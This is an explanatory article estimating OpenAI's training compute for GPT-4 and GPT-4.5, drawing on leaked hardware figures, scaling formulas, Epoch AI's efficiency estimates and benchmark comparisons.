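# OpenAI's training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and after

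## How training compute is counted, with GPT-4 as the baseline

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. More of it has generally made large language models more capable, and developers have increased it enormously. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, did so with each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor.

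OpenAI has not published a training compute figure for any of the three models. The available figures are estimates by outsiders, who usually give the later models' compute as a multiple of GPT-4's, so the GPT-4 estimate has to come first.

### The unit and the stages of training

Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip running continuously at 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Training totals for large models reach 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) or more.

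Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers state their chips' speeds. It counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 32-bit format is more precise.

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. This produces the base model, and all later training is called post-training. For GPT-4, post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to train it towards the behaviour they prefer. Since late 2024, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

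Training compute covers both stages of the final run behind a released model, but not experiments, abandoned attempts or the compute used to serve users. The boundary is less clear when a developer has a large model write training text for a smaller one, but the usual practice is to count only the smaller model's run.

GPT-4's training compute can be estimated from its pretraining run alone. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, so leaving out post-training lowers the total by only about one percent. Estimates for the later models in the series have to include post-training.

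### What OpenAI published and what leaked

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. According to the report, the model was pretrained on public and licensed data, then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, dataset make-up and training compute, citing competition and safety.

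Compute is nonetheless central to the document, because OpenAI used it to forecast how good GPT-4 would be. The forecast concerned the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. OpenAI fitted this curve to a set of much smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, but never below c, the part that more compute can't remove. The small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve. That is good evidence that compute is worth counting, at least while the training method stays the same. The charts don't show GPT-4's absolute compute, though, because OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's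 compute equals 1.

The absolute numbers come from a leak, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) on 10 July 2023, with details gathered from many sources. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* summarised the circulating figures: about 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), about 13 trillion tokens of training data and a training cost of about $63 million. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, attributes two more figures to leaked data that SemiAnalysis analysed: around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days.

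### Estimating from the hardware

One way to estimate a training run is to ask how much calculation the machines could have done:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. Among 22 models with known values, Epoch AI found that utilization rose only slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

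The analyst tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, worked the sum for GPT-4 with a utilization of 33 percent. An A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Assuming 100 days of training instead of 90 gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵. If utilization also varies across its typical range, the estimate falls between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵. So if the chip count and duration are right, a wrong guess about utilization within its typical range would change the estimate by less than a factor of two.

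The $63 million cost figure is also consistent. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours, which works out to a little more than a dollar per chip-hour.

### Estimating from the arithmetic

The other method ignores the machines and counts the operations that the training procedure requires:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much compute, or four more FLOP per parameter. A token used more than once in training counts each time.

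The word "active" is needed for designs like GPT-4's. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. According to the leak, GPT-4 is instead a mixture of experts, in which part of the network consists of parallel blocks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Patel and Wong attribute this choice to the cost of serving users. A dense model with a trillion parameters could not generate text at a comfortable speed even on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, because the server must read every parameter from memory for each token it generates.

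With the leaked 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The figure of 280 billion active parameters is roughly consistent with the rest of the leak. The Decoder's summary describes 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. The 16 experts add up to about 1.8 trillion parameters, which matches the stated total. The two active experts account for 222 billion of the 280 billion, leaving about 58 billion for the parts of the network that every token passes through. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* instead puts the active parameters at roughly 200 billion, which would lower the compute estimate to 1.6 × 10²⁵. Using the full 1.8 trillion in the formula would give 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is more than six times too high.

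Since the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a model with half the parameters trained on twice the text takes the same compute. For any given amount of compute, some balance of the two yields the lowest loss. This balance is called "Chinchilla optimal", after a 2022 model from DeepMind, whose researchers worked it out. Overtraining means going past that balance, with a smaller model and more text. It wastes some training compute, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Wong argued that serving costs exceed training costs several times over, so overtraining makes sense for any model a company means to deploy. This matters for the rest of the GPT series because outsiders often infer a model's size from its price or speed, but size alone does not determine training compute, since a small model may have been trained on a very large amount of text.

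### How firm the GPT-4 figure is

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, based on training hardware and duration. The arithmetic method gives a figure within a few percent of that.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use figures from the same leak. Engineers usually calculate utilization by dividing the operations a model requires by the operations its chips could have performed, so a source who knew the parameters, tokens, chips and days could have derived the 33 percent from them. In that case, the hardware method only repeats the arithmetic one. The match does show that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another, which invented or garbled numbers probably would not be.

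Figures from Inflection, a start-up, provide a partial check. The company reported that its model Inflection-2 used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and later wrote that the successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, because it performs better across a range of tests. If so, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection did not build GPT-4 either, and may have based its comparison on the same rumours.

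Epoch AI's documentation lists its GPT-4 figure as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, the loosest of its three grades. That grade stands for a 90 percent interval of a factor of 31 in either direction, which here runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The table of large models gives the same estimate a milder label, "Low-precision". The wide interval makes sense as a general warning about secondhand reports, but it seems too pessimistic for GPT-4 because the leaked details fit together well. Several of them would have to be wrong at once for the estimate to be off by more than a factor of two or so.

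When nothing has leaked about a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. For each of many tests, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true values for known models and trying to recover them. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, it estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, was off by a factor of 4.6, and the average error was a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation can raise their scores without any more training.

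An error in the GPT-4 baseline would change the compute figures for later models but not the ratios between them. If GPT-4 used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model with ten times its compute used 3 × 10²⁶. Forecasters also use GPT-4 as a unit of comparison. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* describes a possible future training run of 10²⁹ FLOP as 5,000 times GPT-4.

### Effective compute

A count of operations misses the fact that training methods improve. The same number of FLOP bought a better model in 2025 than in 2023, and researchers account for this with a second quantity:

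effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one to produce an equally good model, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old one.

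Epoch AI estimates that pretraining efficiency grows about threefold a year. The figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves steadily with time, and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. This estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's summary of the study, which has the same title, gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and the published paper widened it to 2 to 22 months. The wider interval is equivalent to yearly growth of between 1.5 and 64 times, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still gave those bounds in February 2026.

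The width of that interval matters more as the growth compounds. Two years after GPT-4, a training run of exactly the same size would have 9 times GPT-4's effective compute if growth were 3 times a year. It would have a little over twice GPT-4's at the lower bound and about 4,000 times at the upper bound.

Other estimates fall on both sides of 3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale of capability, and its central estimate is about 9 times a year among leading models, with a range from 3 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 times a year for algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. The estimates differ partly because they include different things. The 3-times figure covers only pretraining, while the best guess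 in the February 2026 piece is 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

The method behind the 3-times figure is also in doubt because it treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient, which they are not. Parker Whitfill, cited in the February 2026 piece, argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as 9 times lower.

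The size of an efficiency gain may depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the major innovations of 2012 to 2023 from small training runs to see how much each contributed. Earlier work had put the total gain over that period at a factor of 22,000. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature explained less than another factor of 10. They argue that most of the remainder appears only in large runs. Their main example is the step from the LSTM, an older kind of language network, to the Transformer. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the exact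 number is unreliable because the extension goes about five orders of magnitude past the largest experiment. If the general finding holds, effective compute depends on the size of the run and on the older method chosen for comparison, and part of what looks like a steady yearly improvement comes from the growth in physical compute.

Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the count. The small model looks extremely efficient because its total excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Unlike a real efficiency gain of the same size, distillation does not let a developer surpass the larger model's capabilities.

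For pretraining over two or three years, 3 times a year is a reasonable central value, but it is not a measured constant.

### A hundredfold per version number

The best-known rule of thumb about the GPT series is that physical compute increases about a hundredfold with each whole version number. The rule is based on three models. Transformer equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repetitions of GPT-2's training run, which puts GPT-2 at about 10²¹ FLOP. For the largest GPT-3 model, tmychow gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

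| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous whole version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | about 300 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 70 |

One step is 300-fold and the other is somewhat less than 100-fold. Their geometric mean is about 145, so the hundredfold rule is right to the nearest power of ten, and two ratios are too few to expect more precision. OpenAI may have aimed for a hundredfold increase at least once, since Patel and Wong write that the company wanted to scale by 100 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI chooses its product names and doesn't have to tie a number to a particular amount of compute.

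A full version number corresponds to a hundredfold increase in training compute, so half a version number corresponds to a tenfold increase. GPT-4.5 fits this pattern. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that it had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The rule doesn't specify how long a hundredfold increase should take. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in frontier language models' training compute at 5 times a year since 2020. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, which is longer than the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

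From a baseline of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule implied 2 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and 2 × 10²⁷ for GPT-5. Transformer's figure for a GPT-5 on trend is 10²⁷, and the rule is easily loose enough to allow for the difference. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP equals a hundred GPT-4 training runs and would have taken about 25 years on the cluster that trained GPT-4. Chips and data centers have grown a great deal since then. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Fairwater was the largest data center in the world in December 2025, four months after GPT-5's release, yet a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied the entire site for more than four months.

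## GPT-4.5: how large the run was

The rule of a hundredfold increase in compute per version number implied that GPT-4.5's training run would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI has never published the figure. It has said several times that GPT-4.5 was ten times larger or better than GPT-4 in some respect, but its wording varied. Outsiders have also estimated how many chips the run used and for how long. Based on these statements and estimates, the run most likely used about ten times as much physical compute as GPT-4's, though 6 times and 20 times are both possible.

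### Planning the run

Fortune (2025) reported that the model's codename inside OpenAI was Orion. Some of the people who trained it described the work in a recorded discussion that OpenAI released in April 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording, quotes one of them as saying that the project began "basically two years ago or so". The team already knew then that OpenAI would be getting a big new cluster, a group of connected chips that can work on a single job. Preparation took about a year, so training started in roughly spring 2024.

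Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending gives similar dates, with the run probably beginning in May and ending in September. Interconnects also inferred from the model's 2023 knowledge cutoff that training had finished long before the February 2025 release.

The team spent much of the preparation on "derisking runs", which were trials of its planned changes. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the recording, reports that the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, added new elements one at a time, and checked whether the benefit of each one lasted as the runs got bigger. Some changes help a small model but do nothing for a large one, or even harm it, and discovering this midway through the final run would have been very expensive. One large trial, six to nine months before the final run, tested whether the model's design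 suited the hardware. None of these trials count towards GPT-4.5's training compute.

### Training across several clusters

The chips in a large training run usually work in sync. Each group of chips processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results and all apply the same update before starting the next batch, so one late group holds up all the others. In a later account of its networks, OpenAI writes that a single training step can involve many millions of data transfers, and that one late transfer can leave chips idle across the run.

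For GPT-4.5, OpenAI needed more chips than it had in any one cluster, so it spread the run over several. The system that trained GPT-4 could not do this. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the new system needed coordination between clusters, a more reliable network and a different way of managing the run's state, which is everything the chips need to continue from a given step, especially the current values of the parameters. OpenAI hasn't said how many clusters it used or how far apart they were, so they could have been in neighbouring buildings.

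More chips also mean more frequent breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 25,000 chips, the leaked figure for GPT-4, would have a failure about every 105 minutes, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes. Other parts failed too, and the team found that failure rates were especially high early in the run because the hardware was new. At one stage OpenAI's status tracker showed about two years remaining. The team kept fixing problems while the model trained, and some of the fixes helped more than it had expected.

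The hardest faults to trace were in software. One bug caused several seemingly unrelated symptoms, including crashes that occurred only once in hundreds or thousands of steps. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct answer, the sum function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for machine learning. The function accessed the wrong part of memory in rare cases that GPT-4.5's training happened to trigger, and a single fix removed all the symptoms.

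Before the release, there were reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the run. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed them on launch day with Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. He said that pausing a run to diagnose it was normal and that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4 and its reasoning models. Such pauses affect any estimate based on the calendar, because chips that sit idle or repeat lost work still use up days. Average utilization over the whole run is therefore lower than on a good day.

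OpenAI also trained the model with low-precision arithmetic, a detail Chua noticed in the launch video and reported in *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*. Storing numbers in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 saves memory and lets a chip do more operations per second, but it introduces rounding errors that can make training unstable. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI didn't say which format it used or for how much of the calculation, so estimates based on the chips could be off by up to a factor of two.

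### What OpenAI said was ten times larger

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), came closest to saying that the factor of ten referred to compute. It attributes the model to more compute and data, "along with architecture and optimization innovations". Its conclusion begins, "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the sentence implies, without stating outright, that GPT-4.5 had about ten times the compute of the model before it. The post gives no figure in FLOP.

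OpenAI (2025) made a different claim in the system card, a document about the model's safety tests released the same day. It called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and described it as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". OpenAI began the same sentence by saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but Fortune reported that it deleted that statement within hours. The introduction to the *GPT-4.5 system card* now on OpenAI's website describes the model as the company's largest and gives no multiple.

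The card's "more than 10x" describes efficiency, which is different from the amount of compute. It is very unlikely to refer to the efficiency of serving users, since GPT-4.5 cost more to use than GPT-4 had at its launch. It may refer to training efficiency. Epoch AI's central estimate is that this improves 3x a year, or 9x over two years, so "more than 10x" would be an ordinary improvement for the time. Such a gain would be in addition to any increase in the number of chips. Someone at OpenAI may also have been told that the run used ten times the compute and mistakenly recorded this as an efficiency gain.

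Chen explained the name to Kantrowitz by saying that OpenAI can predict what it will gain from an order of magnitude of improvement in training compute "and in efficiency improvements", and that the new model matched the prediction for a GPT-4.5. This could mean ten times the compute plus efficiency gains, or a tenfold increase from compute and efficiency together. In the second case, the tenfold figure would refer to effective compute.

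The target described in the recording was a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4. Intelligence has no unit that would make this literal, so the phrase probably refers to the improvement that OpenAI's scaling curve predicted for a tenfold increase in compute. The engineers also discussed what they would need for "another 10x jump". They mostly listed needs for running more hardware, such as better tolerance of failures, which suggests they thought of GPT-4.5 as a tenfold jump in hardware too.

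One speaker explained that OpenAI had treated each whole version number as a hundredfold increase. This is consistent with Hamamoto's report that the team put a future GPT-5.5 at roughly 1,000 times GPT-4, since one and a half versions at that rate is a 1,000-fold increase. By the same convention, GPT-4.5 would be a tenfold step, but Epoch AI suspects that the model was also an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the name after seeing the result, and the name is weak evidence of what the company had planned.

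The plainest statement about GPT-4.5's physical compute comes from outside OpenAI. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, said the model used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. He had access to the model for a few days before its release and may have heard the number from former colleagues at OpenAI, but the notes don't give a source.

### Whether the ten included efficiency

It makes a great difference whether the ten is physical or effective compute. Suppose that it is effective compute and that training efficiency had grown 3 times a year for two years. Efficiency would then account for a factor of 9, leaving very little for physical compute:

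10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 times GPT-4, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 35 percent utilization, fewer than 9,000 H100s could do that much calculation in 90 days, and a cluster of 40,000 would finish in 19 days. OpenAI would have had no reason to join several clusters together for such a run, and its engineers would not have faced hardware failures on a new scale. For the run to last 90 days on 40,000 chips, utilization would have to be below 8 percent.

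This test depends on the rate of efficiency growth, which is very uncertain. At the lower bound of 1.5 times a year, efficiency improves 2.25 times in two years, which leaves a 4.4-fold increase in physical compute, to about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly below the lowest figure that the cluster evidence allows. The tenfold increase could therefore refer to effective compute only if efficiency grew very slowly and the cluster was also near the small end of the estimates. It is much more likely that physical compute grew about tenfold.

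tmychow keeps the two quantities apart. There the ten is pretraining compute, and efficiency improves by an assumed 4 times a year, or 16 times over two years. GPT-4.5 then had 160 times GPT-4's effective compute. With growth of 3 times a year the figure is 90. Anyone who compares GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 is therefore looking at the effect of much more than a tenfold increase, if efficiency gains of this size are real.

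### Compute and cost from the chips

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price of renting a chip. For OpenAI's other models it started from a total in FLOP, but it used this method for GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration. The chip count is based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate.

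Each input is a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which means that Epoch AI sees a 10 percent chance of a value below the range and a 10 percent chance of one above it. The ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A calculation in FLOP also needs a utilization. A figure of 35 percent is towards the low end of the usual 30 to 50, which seems right for new hardware with many interruptions. With all the low values, the hardware formula gives:

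40,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The high values give:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 1.43 × 10⁷ ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. The middle column of the table below uses the geometric mean of each range, which is the natural midpoint when the uncertainty is multiplicative.

| | All low values | Middle values | All high values |
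|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The middle estimate is 11 times GPT-4's compute, close to the factor of ten that OpenAI and Karpathy mentioned. The estimate is independent of those statements unless Epoch AI had them in mind when it set its ranges. The close match is partly luck, because the figure for GPT-4's compute could be off by tens of percent.

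Nearly all of this compute probably went into pretraining. OpenAI's system card describes new supervision techniques combined with established post-training methods, such as learning from human feedback. The established methods were similar to those used for the earlier GPT-4o, but the card doesn't say how much compute the new techniques took. GPT-4.5 did not go through the extensive reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute was therefore probably close to a tenfold increase in total training compute.

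The middle cost estimate is about six times the leaked $63 million figure for GPT-4, while the compute is about eleven times as large. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as the A100s that trained GPT-4 and rents for about twice as much.

In its essay on GPT-5, Epoch AI gives two other figures for GPT-4.5's cost. It assumes about $200 million for pretraining in a worked example, but in a note to that example it expects the cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spent on training its model Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization, $200 million buys 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million buys 3.1 × 10²⁶, or 6 and 15 times GPT-4's compute. Both fall within the range in the table, but the gap between them shows how uncertain even a single organisation's estimates are.

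### Why the full range is too wide

The outer columns of the table exaggerate the uncertainty. The lowest total combines an unusually small cluster with an unusually short run. Each has a 10 percent chance of falling below its range, so if the two are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that both do. Usually, one error is smaller than the other, or the two are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

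When independent uncertainties multiply, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their logarithms combine like the two short sides of a right triangle. The cluster size is uncertain by a factor of 1.58 on either side of its middle value and the duration by a factor of 1.35. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.46 and 0.30:

√(0.46² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.55

This corresponds to a factor of 1.73. Dividing and multiplying the middle estimate by 1.73 gives a range of 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 19 times GPT-4. This range has an 80 percent probability, the same as each of Epoch AI's input ranges. Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together would give a wider range, with a probability of about 92 percent. The cost estimate has a third uncertain input, and its 80 percent range is about $200 million to $750 million.

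The inputs may not be independent. OpenAI probably had a target for the size of the run and would have trained for longer with fewer chips, which would narrow the range further. But the calculation treats utilization as known. If utilization has its own 80 percent range of 30 to 50 percent, the compute range widens to 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A more basic uncertainty is which chips trained GPT-4.5. Satellite images can show buildings and cooling equipment, but not which chips worked on which job. OpenAI might have used only part of the Goodyear site or added clusters elsewhere. Its announcement mentions only "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural.

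### Nesov's higher estimates

In early 2025, Vladimir Nesov, an independent commentator on AI hardware, suggested a higher figure for GPT-4.5 of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 14 times GPT-4's compute, and considered 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible.

The lower of the two figures starts from a claim that three buildings at Goodyear held 100,000 H100s. One building with 32,000 chips, running for three months at 40 percent utilization, produces about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the whole site about three times as much. Compared with the middle estimate from Epoch AI's inputs, Nesov assumes 1.6 times as many chips and slightly higher utilization, but only three quarters of the duration. These differences largely offset one another, so the result is only 1.3 times as high. The main uncertainty is whether all 100,000 chips were ready in time, which Epoch AI's range treats as the optimistic case.

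The figure of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumes low-precision training. Using 8-bit numbers would have doubled each chip's peak speed, and the extra operations would count in full because FLOP counts normally ignore precision. Nesov thought it would be surprising if OpenAI had taken this risk on its first run of this size. In practice, the gain is also less than twofold, because some calculations need more precise numbers and the chips still have to wait for the network. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be almost 30 times the size of GPT-4's, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's repeated references to a tenfold increase.

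Nesov also took the model's high price as a sign that it had many active parameters and that OpenAI had trained it on close to the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Under Nesov's assumptions, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies up to about 630 billion active parameters and nearly 80 trillion tokens, including repeats.

Interconnects guessed at a similar size, about 600 billion active parameters, with only twice GPT-4's data. If GPT-4 had 13 trillion tokens, that means 26 trillion, and the arithmetic formula gives:

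6 × 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Two models of almost the same size thus differ threefold in compute because one is trained on three times as much text. Interconnects intended its numbers to illustrate a tenfold increase, from five times the parameters and twice the data. But 600 billion is only three times its own figure for GPT-4's active parameters, so the increase is sixfold. Interconnects says these numbers aren't based on a leak. The team said in the recording that it was short of some kinds of data, which would fit a model that grew more in parameters than in text, but the remark doesn't show how much more. No one has published reliable parameter or token counts for GPT-4.5, so the arithmetic method can't yet improve on the estimates from the chips.

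### OpenAI's largest run

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model, referring primarily to the model's size. Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI also trained it with more computing power and data than any earlier release.

The claim about computing power is well supported. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, the main model OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5 is twice the top of that range. Nesov gave a much higher figure for GPT-4o, 10²⁶ FLOP, which another commentator disputed, but he still put it at only a third of GPT-4.5's compute. The claim about data is less certain. If OpenAI heavily overtrained GPT-4o, the smaller model, to make it cheap to serve, it may have processed more tokens in training than GPT-4.5 did.

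GPT-4.5 was therefore by a wide margin the largest pretraining run of any model OpenAI had released, and it was still the largest when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A later model surpassed it during 2026, at the latest GPT-6 Astra in September. Outside OpenAI, xAI's Grok 4, released later in 2025, probably took more compute to train. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher, Rapha Gontijo Lopes, calling GPT-4.5 "(probably) the largest model in the world", but that remark was about the model's size, not its training compute.

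## What GPT-4.5 gained from ten times the compute

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, on every capability test in its launch announcement of 27 February 2025. Its scores were at least as good as the record of earlier models would suggest for a tenfold increase in compute, even though many observers concluded that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. The model's main problem was its cost. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini cost about a fiftieth as much to use and was far better at mathematics.

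### The launch results

GPT-4o is the best available comparison for judging the effect of size. Epoch AI's estimated range for its training compute is centred near GPT-4's, and OpenAI used similar post-training methods for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Neither model reasons at length before answering. The differences between them therefore come mostly from pretraining, although OpenAI probably improved its pretraining methods as well as adding compute. By contrast, OpenAI trained o3-mini, a small model, to write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

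OpenAI published these scores:

| Test | Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

Size had its clearest advantage over reasoning in factual recall. SimpleQA tests this with short questions that models answer without searching the web. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, smaller models probably score lower because they know less about the world. Reasoning for longer doesn't help much if a model never learned the fact, and the reasoning model o3-mini got only 15 percent right.

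OpenAI also advertised a lower hallucination rate for GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA, 37.1 percent compared with GPT-4o's 61.8 percent. For both models, the hallucination rate and the share of correct answers add up to almost 100 percent, so they hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-4.5 hallucinated less because it got more answers right, not because it was better at declining when it didn't know. The reasoning model o1 got 47 percent right and 44 percent wrong, and declined to answer the other 9 percent. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 answered 78 percent correctly, compared with 55 percent for o1, but hallucinated at nearly the same rate.

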